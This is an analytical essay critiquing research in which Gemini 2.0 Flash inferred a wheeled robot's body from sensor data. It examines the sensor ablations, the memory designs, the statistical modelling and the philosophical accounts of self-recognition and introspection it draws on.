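### Why one robot cannot show tracking

A slope is undefined for a single robot because calculating it requires at least two bodies of different sizes. The 141 trials and 657 answers in the published run all concern the same body. They could show how much the reports vary, but not whether the reports would change with the robot's body.

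Dellibarda Varela and colleagues acknowledge that their study "intentionally focuses on a single embodied robotic platform" and that this limits its empirical validation. They suggest testing robots with very different bodies, and also comparing robots with similar sensors and movements to see whether the system forms a distinct self-model for each or much the same one for all. But they think such comparisons "would not challenge the validity of the present findings" and would only test how far those findings generalise.

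That is true of the narrow finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash described this robot as a mobile indoor robot. But the paper also concludes that such systems can infer their own embodiment from sensorimotor experience, and a test on a second robot could challenge this. If the model gave the same description for a robot three times as tall, the partial match with the Mecabot would be a coincidence.

Consistency within the run can't replace a test on a second body either. Dellibarda Varela interprets the steady size scores as a sign that the model can produce stable predictions. But the model read its previous answer before writing each new one, so some stability was built in. Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked vision-language models, which take images and text, for the distance between two marked regions of a scene. They repeated each question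 across two to ten views of the same pair of regions, with 1,308 questions in all.

The real distance is the same from every viewpoint, so a model that measures well should give consistent answers. Many of the models gave consistent but wrong answers. The best general-purpose model was off by 6.2 metres on average, compared with 4.6 for ZoeDepth, a program built to estimate depth. Outdoor driving scenes account for much of the error. Bhat and Yamasaki conclude that consistency across views does not prove that a model uses the geometry of the scene, since answers that come mostly from a prior are stable too. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, but the objection to using stability as evidence applies to any model.

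In the thesis, Dellibarda Varela proposes repeating the experiment with GPT, DeepSeek or Claude, and with other robots including humanoids, as future work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat. The nearest work with a newer model is *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026), in which GPT-5.1 steered a physical mobile robot using low-resolution camera images. The model had to navigate and find a toy, but it did not have to describe the robot. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid learns to pick out its own body in camera images by comparing them with the state of its joints, but it does not describe its size or form.

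### How well newer models estimate size

Without a repeat of the Madrid task on newer models, the most relevant evidence about them comes from tests in which they estimate the size of objects in pictures. Those estimates should be easier, because the model can see the object, while the Madrid robot's camera did not show the robot.

*Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models photographs of indoor scenes and the real measurements of a few objects, then asked for those of another. It scored each answer against ten tolerances, from 50 per cent down to 5, so an answer off by 12 per cent meets eight of them and earns 80 points out of 100. An answer off by more than half earns none. On questions about size, people scored 81.5, GPT-5-mini 38.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34.7. Both models are small and fast, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Xi and colleagues also raised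 an open model's score from 40.4 to 52.7 by training it with rewards for accurate numbers.

On the same scale, the model's average estimate in the Madrid experiment with all sensors available would score about 7 points under the published labels and about 47 if height comes first. A copy of the whale sample would score 50. The comparison with *Metric-Bench* is rough, since that test covers visible objects and scores each answer separately. Still, this scale measures only the accuracy of the robot's size estimate, while the judge's scale does not.

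Prior knowledge can let a model answer many questions that seem to require looking. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) collected 331 questions about objects in everyday scenes, such as how tall a microwave is, and measured the answers with a tape. A single photograph from an unknown camera does not determine an object's size, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. ChatGPT 5.5 received only the questions and came within 10 per cent of the right answer 36.9 per cent of the time. All twelve open vision-language models did worse with the photographs, and the best two reached 30.8 per cent. One person who estimated the sizes from the photographs reached 39.3 per cent.

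The photographs still helped the two best open models. ChatGPT 5.5 is a different model with a strong prior of its own, whereas these two scored only 20.8 and 24.8 per cent without photographs and gained 10 and 6 points respectively with them.

To find out what the models took from the pictures, Meivar and colleagues changed one piece of evidence at a time. Their tests come close to a measurement of tracking:

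- They covered everything except the wrong object, so that a question about a microwave might come with a picture of a cup. Accuracy fell reliably in eight of the twelve models, by about 20 points in the worst case.
- They enlarged or shrank a cut-out of the object on a grey background. If the answers had followed the size in the image, the larger version would have produced estimates 2.33 times those for the smaller one. No model showed this. Enlarging the object left the typical answer unchanged in all twelve.
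- They warped the whole photograph to disturb its perspective. Only one model became reliably less accurate under both kinds of warping.

Ignoring the enlargement is reasonable, because a cut-out on grey gives no clue to distance. But together with the other two results, it suggests that the models mostly recognise an object and recall a typical size for it. Meivar and colleagues conclude that an estimate in centimetres "should not be treated as a measurement". *QuantiPhy* (2025), which they cite, tested models on size, speed and acceleration in video and likewise found that they often relied more on prior knowledge than on the video.

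The weak use of perspective matters most for the Madrid robot, because estimating the height of the lens from the horizon depends on perspective. Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the twelve models, so it may have used perspective better than they did, but nobody has shown that it can.

Newer versions do not always improve on this. In *CityToolVQA* (2026), a test with city scenes seen from low altitude, Qwen3.6-27B scored 9.5 per cent on absolute size and the later Qwen3.8-27B scored 8.9. Extra software can help more with distance than with size. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) connected a small Qwen model to programs that detect objects and calculate distances and sizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its distance score rose from 0.46 to 0.74, but its object-size score rose only from 0.58 to 0.61. The size score reached 0.97 when Grange and Glantz supplied the objects' true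 three-dimensional outlines, so the calculation was almost perfect when it started from correct measurements.

### Descriptions from design files

An engineer who wants a robot to state its width correctly can give the model the number. An early example is the "robot resume" in *EMOS* (2024), a system by Chen, Yu and colleagues for teams of different kinds of robots. A language model reads each robot's design file, which lists its parts, joints and dimensions, and uses software to calculate how the robot can move. It then writes a summary of the robot's physical abilities, which the system uses to plan tasks.

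A description read from a file can be accurate to the millimetre, and across several robots with correct files its slope would be 1. But it changes with the body only if someone updates the file. If someone bolts a wide tray to the robot without doing so, the model will go on reporting the old width. A model can also misread a file. The Mecabot manual lists unlabelled dimensions in different orders, so a model that always took the last number as the height would wrongly report that a Mecabot Pro is 581 millimetres tall. A worker judging a narrow gap is still better off with a figure from a file than with an estimate from photographs, but that figure is no evidence that the model can learn about its body through its sensors.

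Access to files also makes it harder to interpret reports that sound like discoveries. For *I Gave an AI a Body*, a project at the MIT Media Lab, Clarke connected an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 to a shape display, a grid of 30 × 30 pins that move up and down. He asked the agent to discover who it was through this physical form and gave it the display's code so that it could write and run its own movements. According to Clarke, the agent raised the outer ring of pins to feel where it ended and described having edges for the first time.

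The code that controls the pins presumably contains the grid's size, so the agent could have known where its edges were before it moved anything. Clarke does not mention any sense of touch in the pins, and he describes the agent's camera and hearing as additional senses it received later. If the motors in the outer ring had failed, the code would have been the same, and without a sensor to detect the fault, the agent would probably have described the same edges.

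## How senses and memory change the description

Dellibarda Varela had only one robot, so he couldn't change the body to see whether the description changed too, but he could change what the model received. In an ablation, a researcher removes one input, keeps the rest and compares the results. If the answers get worse without the camera, the model was using the camera.

If the answers stay the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the missing input or got the same information from another one. A person with two thermometers in a room can lose either one and still know the temperature, so the loss doesn't show whether they ever looked at the missing thermometer. The result of an ablation also depends on how the researcher measures success. In Madrid the measure was the LLM judge's score, so a better score without a sensor doesn't necessarily mean the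 description was more accurate.

Dellibarda Varela removed five inputs in turn and deleted the references to each missing sensor from the prompt. He doesn't mention lifting the ban on "unknown", so a model without a camera presumably still had to state what it was. The tests therefore could not show whether it would have recognised that it had lost useful evidence. The table gives the average scores out of 5, with a description in words for the run without the running summary:

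| Input removed | Identity | Size | Movement | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.14 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Running summary | Erratic | Erratic | Erratic | Similar to the full run |
| Camera | 1.66 | 3.59 | 3.04 | No picture to describe |
| Odometry | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.19 | 2.56 |
| IMU | 3.59 | 3.99 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| LiDAR | 2.84 | 3.96 | 2.78 | 2.64 |

The last column roughly shows how much a score varies by chance. The model described its surroundings from the current photograph, so removing the odometry, IMU or LiDAR should not have affected this score. These averages differ by less than 0.1. Scores for identity and size probably vary more from run to run, because the running summary can carry an unusual early answer into hundreds of later ones.

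The hand-driven runs included the same ablations, again with similar scores. Dellibarda Varela attributes the small differences to variations in the path and the sensor data. This similarity makes the main differences in the table less likely to be accidents of one recording. However, the thesis presents the hand-driven averages in a bar chart, without sample answers or the number of runs, so it is unclear whether the model made the same mistakes for the same reasons.

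### The drone error

Of the four sensors, the camera had the largest effect on identity. Without it, the average score fell by about half, and the model often described itself as an "Autonomous inspection drone, holding a fixed position for environmental monitoring."

In answer 291 from this run, the model had received an upward acceleration of 10.2 metres per second squared and took it as a sign of "a vertical ascent or significant upward thrust". It concluded that it was probably jumping or flying. But gravity accounts for about 9.8 of this even when the robot is still, which leaves only 0.4. A wheel crossing a joint in the floor could cause that difference briefly, and a slightly miscalibrated sensor could cause it constantly.

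The model's interpretation was also physically absurd. A robot accelerating upward at 10.2 metres per second squared would rise about five metres in one second, above the ceiling of most laboratories. The model still had position data in this run and could have used them to correct the mistake. Wheel odometry can't measure a climb, so any height coordinate in those data should have stayed at zero.

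The robot's guess that it was a drone was less absurd than its reasoning. Propellers hold up a hovering drone just as the floor holds up a robot, so the drone's accelerometer also reads about 9.8 m/s². Acceleration data alone can't distinguish the two, but a photograph taken about 20 centimetres above a laboratory floor makes a wheeled machine much more likely. The claim to be "holding a fixed position" is harder to defend, because the robot was driving around the room.

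Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the error as a default to flight when the model can't see that it is touching the ground. This fits the results, but the prompt may also have contributed, because its sample reply gives a blue whale's type of movement as "flying". Dellibarda Varela writes that no trace of the sample appeared in any test. That may be true of the whale and the red car, but flying did appear in this test. The model gave the acceleration as its reason, so it may not have taken the idea from the sample. A run with a swimming or rolling whale in the sample could have settled this.

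The running summary seems to have made the error worse. According to answer 291, the acceleration "strengthens my previous assessment" of a possible ability to fly. But gravity produces nearly the same reading at every step, so a model that counts each repetition as new evidence will become more confident without gaining any new information.

The scores fit this explanation. Without the camera, the trend line for movement fell by about one point over 657 observations (0.0016 per observation), and the one for size fell by about half a point (0.0007 per observation). The descriptions in this run became worse over time even though the memory was in place. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues credit the memory design with preventing hallucinations, which are confident statements without a basis in the data.

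Restoring the camera corrects the kind of machine the model reports being, but camera images don't necessarily show a model where its body is. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine vision-language models that controlled a body with arms and legs. The models received images from the body's viewpoint and a text history, but no data on limb position or touch. The legs and feet collided with objects in 28 to 45 per cent of steps, the arms and hands in 20 to 35 per cent, and the head in under 7 per cent. In one case, an arm knocked over a chair that had been plainly visible a few frames earlier, and the model never registered the contact.

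*HumanCLAW* attributes part of this blindness to the missing body signals. Such signals might well help, but the Madrid results suggest they aren't enough. Gemini received motion data from both odometry and the IMU, and its identity score rose when either was missing.

### Better scores with fewer sensors

Removing any one of the four sensors raised the size score. With all four sensors and memory, the model had its highest average score only for movement. It did best on identity without odometry, on size without the IMU and on environment without LiDAR, though the lead for environment is too small to matter. In the thesis, Dellibarda Varela nevertheless writes that full sensing with memory gave the most consistent results, "outperforming every ablation condition". This may be true of consistency, if it means fewer swings between answers, but not of the average scores.

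The run without odometry has the highest average across the four scores, at 3.38, followed by the run without the IMU at 3.27 and the full run at 3.09. The size scores are not very reliable, because removing odometry raised the size score even though the average percentage error grew. If we exclude size, the run without odometry still comes first, at 3.18 compared with 3.08 for the full run.

Dellibarda Varela suggests data overload as one explanation, meaning that the model estimates its size better when it has less to interpret. The results don't fit this explanation well, though it is reasonable because long inputs can distract language models. The odometry consists of up to ten numbers: three for position, four for orientation and three for velocity. The LiDAR data consist of eight numbers and the acceleration of three. Removing any one of these three inputs raised the size score by almost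 the same amount, between 0.82 and 0.85. Removing the photograph, by far the largest input, raised it by only 0.45.

Overload also doesn't explain why the identity score fell by 0.43 points without LiDAR. The input was also small for a model chosen for its skill with large datasets: about twenty numbers, a photograph, a short summary and the instructions.

Misleading data may explain the gains better than too much data does. The identity score rose from 3.27 to 3.59 without the IMU, perhaps because the model had sometimes mistaken the IMU's gravity reading for lift, even with a camera. But this doesn't explain the larger gain without odometry, which contains nothing so easy to misread.

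The gap in size scores could also be a coincidence. Averages of 3.96, 3.98 and 3.99 mean that the judge gave a 4 to almost every answer in those three runs, whereas it gave a 3 to most answers in the full run. Each answer revises the one before, so a run may keep roughly the size it started with. If three runs happened to settle on a box that looked like a typical robot and one settled on a smaller box, the scores would show this gap even if no sensor affected size. A similar gap in the hand-driven runs would be evidence against coincidence, but it could still come from something else the ablated prompts had in common, such as being shorter.

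The revised paper emphasises that the senses compensate for one another. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that removing the odometry, IMU or LiDAR causes only minor changes, because the signals overlap or the model can infer the missing one from the others. They compare this to the way blind people's hearing may become more acute.

The comparison is loose because a blind person's brain changes with experience, while nothing in the experiment retrained Gemini after it lost a sensor. If other sensors supplied the missing information, that would be redundancy, like the second thermometer. The ablations can't establish redundancy either, since removing a sensor that the model ignored would also leave the scores almost unchanged. Removing two overlapping sensors together would help distinguish these cases. Redundancy would also keep scores steady, so it can't explain why the size score rose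 by more than 0.8 points. And it is hard to see how the model could infer the distance to an obstacle behind the robot from the robot's speed, acceleration and a forward-facing photograph.

The scoring can also make a sensor such as LiDAR appear important. An answer needs relevant details, such as sensors, to earn a 4 for identity, and the judge's example of a 4 for movement mentions avoiding obstacles detected by LiDAR. Without LiDAR, the prompt no longer mentioned proximity to obstacles, so the model had less reason to write about proximity sensors or obstacle avoidance. Both scores could therefore have fallen even if the model understood its body just as well.

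The movement scores also don't support the conclusion that vision matters most for movement. Dellibarda Varela writes that neither the odometry nor the IMU has an effect comparable to the camera's, but the average movement score fell by 0.33 points without the camera, 0.44 without the IMU and 0.59 without LiDAR. He may have given more weight to the erratic answers and the belief in flight, which are more serious errors than a low average suggests.

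Without odometry, the model had no direct record of its position, orientation or speed, yet its movement score fell by only 0.18. It may have compared the new photograph with its earlier description of the scene. But the judge also accepted phrases such as "moving forward at low speed", which a model could guess for almost any indoor robot.

### Memory as a summary, a full log or nothing

The model normally had a running summary of its earlier estimates. Dellibarda Varela also tested it with no memory, and separately with a complete log of everything so far. The model behaved very differently in the three conditions.

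The instruction to give the summary and the new data equal weight can be modelled as setting each new estimate halfway between the last estimate and the latest evidence. The first guess then makes up half of the second estimate, a quarter of the third and only about 3 per cent of the sixth. If the errors in the evidence are random and independent, the estimates eventually vary about 42 per cent less than the evidence does. But an error that all the evidence shares, such as mistaking gravity for thrust, doesn't shrink at all, so this kind of summary can make the answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

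Gemini was revising text, so it may not have followed this rule even approximately. Its size scores stayed near 3 almost from the start, which could mean it kept its early estimate much longer than it would have under equal weighting.

Without memory, the model started again at each observation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that scores alternated between 0 and 5, particularly for movement. Only the environment scores stayed much as before. The published graphs show the test that Dellibarda Varela calls the most significant of this kind, so other runs may have been less extreme.

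The swings between 0 and 5 show that a single observation was sometimes enough for a top mark. The summary was therefore not essential for a good answer, but it helped to keep the answers consistent. Part of the reason may be how the data arrived. If different sensors sent data at different moments, as the count of 657 observations suggests, one answer without memory might be based on a photograph and the next on three acceleration values. The summary would then have combined data from different sensors as well as from different times, and removing it would be enough to cause the swings.

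Dellibarda Varela is right that a pattern such as exploring a room in a spiral can't appear in one snapshot. He interprets the result more broadly, writing that memory is "the very representation of movement itself" because a system without it perceives only disconnected snapshots. But a single odometry reading includes velocity, so it can show that the robot is moving, how fast and in which direction. The running summary consisted of the model's own descriptions, so it preserved an earlier position only if the model had written it down.

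For the third version, Dellibarda Varela replaced the summary with an exact copy of all the model's earlier answers and sensor readings. This gave the model far more information about its past, but the results became much worse. For more than 600 observations, it repeated its first guess about what it was, even when new data contradicted that guess. In one of these tests, its answer throughout was "living being (human)", the only time in the study that it identified itself as a person.

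The prompt may have contributed to that first guess by calling the model "a new existing being" and referring to its past "thoughts". The repetition is easier to explain, because after 600 steps the log contained hundreds of copies of the same claim and only one record of the current observation. The model's task was also to continue from its past, and repeating the earlier answer did that perfectly. Each repetition then added another copy to the log, which made the next one more likely.

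Dellibarda Varela concludes that the memory's structure and size both matter. The comparison can't separate their effects, because the log was much longer than the summary, was organised differently, and contained raw readings that the summary normally left out. A log of only the last ten observations would have kept the format and removed most of the length.

The claim to be human is also the clearest example of an answer that is consistent but completely wrong. It stayed the same for 600 observations, so by any measure it was more stable than the description that gradually changed from "static sensing unit" to "mobile indoor robot". Dellibarda Varela rightly treats this steadiness as a failure, although he counts the steady size scores in the main run as a strength.

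### The structural equation model

Dellibarda Varela also used structural equation modelling to estimate how the sensors, memory and four types of answer affect one another. This statistical method fits several connected equations at once and can include latent variables, which nobody observes directly. A psychologist might use it to estimate how income affects anxiety and how anxiety affects sleep, treating anxiety as a latent variable that causes people's questionnaire answers.

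Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the model in two equations:

Y = Λη + ε

η = Bη + Γξ + ζ

Here Y stands for the judge's four scores, and η for five latent variables: dimension awareness, movement awareness, environmental awareness, self-identification and "past-present memory". The numbers in Λ relate the latent variables to the scores. In the second equation, ξ stands for six inputs: position, orientation, velocity, acceleration, the presence of an image and the presence of memory. The numbers in Γ give the effect of these inputs on the latent variables, and those in B give the effects of the latent variables on one another. The last term in each equation, ε or ζ, covers what the other terms don't explain.

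A computer program then looks for the numbers that best reproduce the correlations in the data. Three indices describe how well it succeeded:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which no variables are related. It was 0.97, where 1 is the best possible value.
- The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) makes a similar comparison but penalises complicated models. It was 0.95.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining mismatch, so lower is better. It was 0.08.

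These values are fairly good. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues required at least 0.95 for the first two and at most 0.08 for the third, so the rounded TLI and RMSEA only just qualify.

The names of the latent variables suggest more than the data contain. A psychologist would usually measure anxiety with several questions, so that the latent variable captures what the answers have in common. Here, each of the four kinds of awareness or identification has only one score, so "movement awareness" is little more than the movement score under another name, including any mistakes the judge made. Past-present memory has no score of its own. It is a combination of the inputs that helps predict the other variables, and nothing in the equations shows that it works like a memory.

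Dellibarda Varela also writes that he arrived at the model after extensive fitting and that it had the highest fit values. He left out LiDAR partly because including it made the fit worse. Trying many structures and keeping the best one is a legitimate way to explore data, but the chosen structure will partly fit chance patterns in those data. Checking it on new runs would show how much of the fit was real. The thesis contains no such check, although there were 141 runs under the same conditions.

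The inputs went through another round of fitting beforehand. Position, orientation, velocity and acceleration each consist of several numbers, but the model needed one value for each. Dellibarda Varela used regression to find the weighted sum of the components that best predicted a "target variable", which he does not name. If the target was one of the judge's scores, he tested the inputs against the same scores he had fitted them to, which would make the effects look stronger than they are.

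Successive answers are also not independent. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the sample size as 657, but each answer incorporates the one before, and the robot's position changes only a little between readings. If all 657 observations were independent, as a standard significance test assumes, a correlation of about 0.08 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. If an input and a score each had a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value, the 657 observations would carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the threshold would rise to about 0.24. The real degree of dependence is unknown, but the design makes some dependence unavoidable.

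Time can also create misleading correlations. The robot's position changed as it drove, while its identity score generally rose as the summary developed. The two can therefore be correlated even if the model never uses one to produce the other.

### Which runs were in the sample?

The model codes memory as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and does the same for the image. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that memory had a significant effect. But in the main run, memory was available throughout, except perhaps at the first observation. An input that never varies can't be shown to affect anything, because there is nothing to compare it with. The method also can't process a constant input, because it standardises each input by dividing by its standard deviation, which would be zero.

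The calculation would work if memory counted as absent at the first observation, but the whole estimate would then depend on that one answer. After standardisation, it would lie more than 25 standard deviations from the average. This was the "static sensing unit" answer, which scored 0 for identity, so it alone could have produced an apparent benefit of memory.

The other possibility is that Dellibarda Varela pooled the main run with the ablation runs, so that memory and the image varied between runs. But if each run had 657 observations, the main run, the one without memory and the one without a camera would total 1,971, and the stated sample of 657 would have to be a selection from them. Neither the thesis nor the paper explains which runs went into the model. Variation in the image is easier to explain, because it could have occurred within the main run if some observations arrived without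 a photograph.

Pooling would also change what the results mean. Removing the camera lowered both the identity score and the movement score, so in a pooled sample the two would rise and fall together even if neither affected the other.

The statistical model and the ablations also disagree about most of the sensors:

| Input | In the statistical model | When removed |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | Significant effect on past-present memory | Identity and size scores rose |
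| Acceleration | No significant effect | Movement score fell by 0.44 |
| LiDAR | Left out as redundant | Identity score fell by 0.43 and movement by 0.59 |

One method uses variation in the readings and the other tests the effect of removing them, so their results need not match exactly. The ablations deserve more weight because the experimenter changed the input. The results do match in showing that descriptions of the surroundings depend on the camera, but this follows from the task, which required the model to describe the photograph.

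### Does identity shape the account of movement?

In the model, self-identification strongly affects movement awareness, while the reverse effect is negligible. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues recognise that this seems backwards, because people learn about their bodies partly by moving them. They explain that Gemini begins with extensive knowledge of the world from its training, so it can first identify what kind of thing it is and then interpret its movement accordingly. For example, if it identifies itself as a drone, it will expect its movement to be flight.

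This explanation is plausible, but a good fit doesn't establish it. A correlation of 0.6 between the identity and movement scores, for example, could arise because identity affects movement, movement affects identity, or the camera affects both. A statistical model can estimate effects in both directions only with further assumptions, such as that some other variable affects one score but not the other. If those assumptions are wrong, the model may also get the direction wrong.

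Dellibarda Varela cites the drone error as support, since a false identity led to false beliefs about movement. But he also writes that the confusion with aerial vehicles generally came from variations in acceleration. In answer 291, the model starts with the acceleration, infers that it is moving upward, and only then becomes more confident that it can fly, so here a mistake about movement contributed to a mistake about the kind of machine.

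The format of the reply raises the same doubt. The prompt lists the fields in the order dimensions, movement, individual and image. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if Gemini kept to this order, it wrote its movement answer before its identity answer, and the first could directly influence the second. A written identity could influence the movement answer only through the previous summary, although the model may also have formed an idea of its identity before writing anything.

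The data could help show whether identity comes first. If it does, a change in the identity answer should tend to precede a change in the movement answer. The published analysis instead compares scores from the same observation. An experimenter could also test the claim directly by writing a false identity, such as "drone", into the running summary while leaving the sensor data unchanged.

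## Recognising oneself or identifying a machine

From the Madrid results, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that a robot connected to a multimodal model can acquire "coherent self-recognition". Their argument has four parts:

1. Nobody told the model what it was.
2. The model came to describe itself as a small, wheeled indoor robot.
3. It worked this out from its own sensor data.
4. Describing oneself correctly from one's own data is self-recognition.

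The factual claims are open to doubt because the prompt contained hints, the quoted answers don't mention wheels, and the model's prior may have influenced its answers. But the identity answers probably depended partly on the sensor data, since they became much worse without the camera. Even if the experiment were repeated with a cleaner prompt and better data, and the model gave an accurate description of the robot that clearly depended on the sensors, it might have identified a machine without recognising it as itself.

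### The minimal self and Rochat's levels

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues build their argument on the minimal self, a basic bodily selfhood. It has two components, body ownership (the sense that a body is one's own) and the sense of agency (the sense of having caused one's own actions). They argue that an individual can have neither until it can recognise itself, which includes distinguishing itself from its surroundings. They therefore claim to have found only a precondition for a minimal self.

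To place the system, they use five levels of self-awareness that the psychologist Philippe Rochat described in young children:

| Level | What it involves | Placing in the revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | Telling events one causes from events one doesn't | Clearly reached |
| Situation | Locating oneself relative to the surroundings | Clearly reached |
| Identification | Recognising one's mirror image as oneself | Partly reached |
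| Permanence | Understanding that one persists over time | Some elements present |
| Meta self-awareness | Considering oneself from other people's perspectives | Outside the study |

There is a good case for this approach. Infants learn about their bodies by gradually finding regularities in what they see and feel, rather than by reflection or from a definition of themselves, and nobody programs the result. Gemini likewise combined a stream of data from one body over time and arrived at a fairly stable description that nobody had written for it. The description relied on inference, but so does much of what people know about their bodies. Someone who reads her height off a mark on a door frame knows her height, even though anyone else could have read the same mark.

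In the thesis, Dellibarda Varela went further and drew a comparison with a four-year-old. Rochat's highest level emerges at around four or five, when children begin to consider how others see them, and the revised paper rightly leaves the comparison out. It also fits the results badly, because a four-year-old still knows what she is when she closes her eyes, whereas Gemini often identified itself as a drone without the camera.

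The paper's more modest placing, at differentiation, still credits the system with too much. Differentiation means distinguishing self-generated events from external ones. A baby who touches her own cheek feels the touch in both her hand and her cheek, but when someone else touches her cheek, she feels it only there. The Madrid model could not make this kind of comparison, because it caused none of the robot's movements and had no record of the commands that did.

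The evidence for situation is indirect. The prompt asked the model to locate itself, but the reply had no field for the robot's position and none of the four scores measured it. The model could have described the photograph and the distances to obstacles without representing where its own body was among them.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues replace Rochat's criterion for identification with a different one. They consider this level only partly reached because the model did not name the Mecabot Pro. But a toddler can recognise herself in a mirror without knowing her species, and an adult who knows his species may fail to recognise himself in an old photograph. The product name would not identify an individual robot either. If two Mecabot Pros stood side by side, "I am a Mecabot Pro" would be true of both and would not help the model tell which one was sending it data.

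The evidence for permanence comes from the running summary, but the prompt required the model to maintain continuity with that summary, so the continuity in its answers was partly due to the instruction. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test recognition over time directly.

They also acknowledge that Rochat's levels may be biased towards humans, and argue that a system with vast knowledge from training should not have to develop as an infant does. This is a fair defence against someone who cites the levels as proof that the model has no self, but it equally weakens the levels as evidence that the model has the beginnings of one.

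### Whose body does the log describe?

Suppose a doctor reads an unlabelled medical chart and correctly concludes that the patient has diabetes, without realising that the chart is her own. She has described herself correctly from her own data, but she hasn't learned that she has diabetes, and she won't change her diet until she finds out whose chart it is. Self-recognition therefore requires connecting the data to oneself, as well as drawing a correct description from it.

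In Madrid, the prompt addressed the model as "you" and presented the data as its own, so the model had to work out what kind of thing had produced the data but did not have to recognise that thing as itself.

Suppose someone replaced the Mecabot's log with one from a delivery robot in another city and left the prompt unchanged. The model would presumably describe itself as a delivery robot. It couldn't detect the swap, because the log was its only connection to the Mecabot. It also isn't clear that the new description would be a mistake. Gemini ran on Google's servers and may have read the log after the drive, so the Mecabot could have been switched off while the model described it. The Mecabot counted as the model's body only because the model received its data and a prompt that called it "you".

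People are rarely in this position with their own limbs. If you feel with your eyes closed that your knee is bent, you may be wrong about how far, but it makes little sense to wonder whether you are feeling somebody else's knee. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, attributes it to both introspection and proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body. The Madrid model lacked this immunity, since an engineer could make it misidentify its body by sending the wrong file.

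The thought experiment would change if the model controlled the robot. If the model sent a command to turn left and then received data showing a turn to the right, it would have evidence that something was wrong with the motors or the source of the data. If hundreds of commands matched the movements that followed, it would have good evidence that the data came from the body it was controlling. It could then learn which body was its own by acting, without relying on the prompt. Comparing commands with movements in this way would also come close to what Rochat means by differentiation.

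Another model or an engineer could read the same 657 observations and also conclude that they came from a mobile indoor robot. If that description were as accurate as Gemini's, the only obvious difference would be that Gemini wrote in the first person, as the prompt required.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out a similar problem with conversations. Any language model can continue another model's conversation history as if it had written the earlier replies, so a report that refers back to them may not come from a single entity. To reduce this problem, they asked models to write something and report on it within one response. The running summary in Madrid was such a history, and Gemini would presumably have accepted one written by GPT or Dellibarda Varela just as readily.

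### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is a way of finding out about one's own mental states without observing one's own behaviour. Philosophers often associate it with privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself walk to the fridge, but someone else has to infer it from what you do or say.

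On the traditional account that Comșa and Shanahan describe, introspection is immediate, meaning that it doesn't pass through anything outside the mind. By this standard, even proprioception, such as a person's sense of where her arms are, is not introspection, because it reaches her mind through her body. Geiping makes a similar distinction. Proprioception has its own receptors, such as the muscle spindles that register how far a muscle has stretched. An observer can also check its results, because an arm has a position whether or not anyone senses it, but can't check an introspective report of a thought in the same way.

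A robot's report of its width resembles proprioception more than introspection, and it is easier to check. Research on introspection is still useful because it deals with the same problem of distinguishing a report that depends on the facts from a well-informed guess. But its experiments are about states inside language models, such as the probabilities a model assigns to words, so their results can't show how well a model would describe a robot's body.

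### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state. We can apply them to the Madrid size estimates if we treat the robot's body as a state of the system, though this stretches his definition.

| Criterion | Requirement | The Madrid size estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | At least two of the three dimensions were off by more than a third |
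| Grounding | The description would change accordingly if the state were different | Unknown, because there was only one body |
| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier outputs | Not met, because each prompt included the model's last estimate |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its own state before it reports it | Unknown, because nobody examined Gemini's internal activity |

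Grounding is the same idea as tracking the body. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model correctly calling itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without having inspected its own architecture.

Lindsey's internality criterion rules out self-knowledge that a model gets by reading its own words. In the main Madrid run, someone who saw only the running summary could have repeated the size estimate without any sensor data. The run without memory avoided this problem, but the information about the body still arrived as input that anyone else could read, so it was not internal in Lindsey's sense.

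The last criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and add "love" without registering anything about its own state until the word appears. Similarly, a model with a robot's manual could turn "581 mm" into "I am 581 millimetres wide" without representing the number as a fact about itself. Lindsey therefore suggests asking a question that the state doesn't answer directly, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts. A robot could similarly be asked whether anything about its body has changed.

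Lindsey tested for grounding with a technique called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes text, while it read a prompt in capital letters. He subtracted the activations for a control prompt, used the difference as a pattern for "all caps", and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

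In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model reported nothing. It also reported the injection before the pattern had affected its text, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models he tested, did this about 20 per cent of the time when he chose the right layer and strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have invented the other details in their answers.

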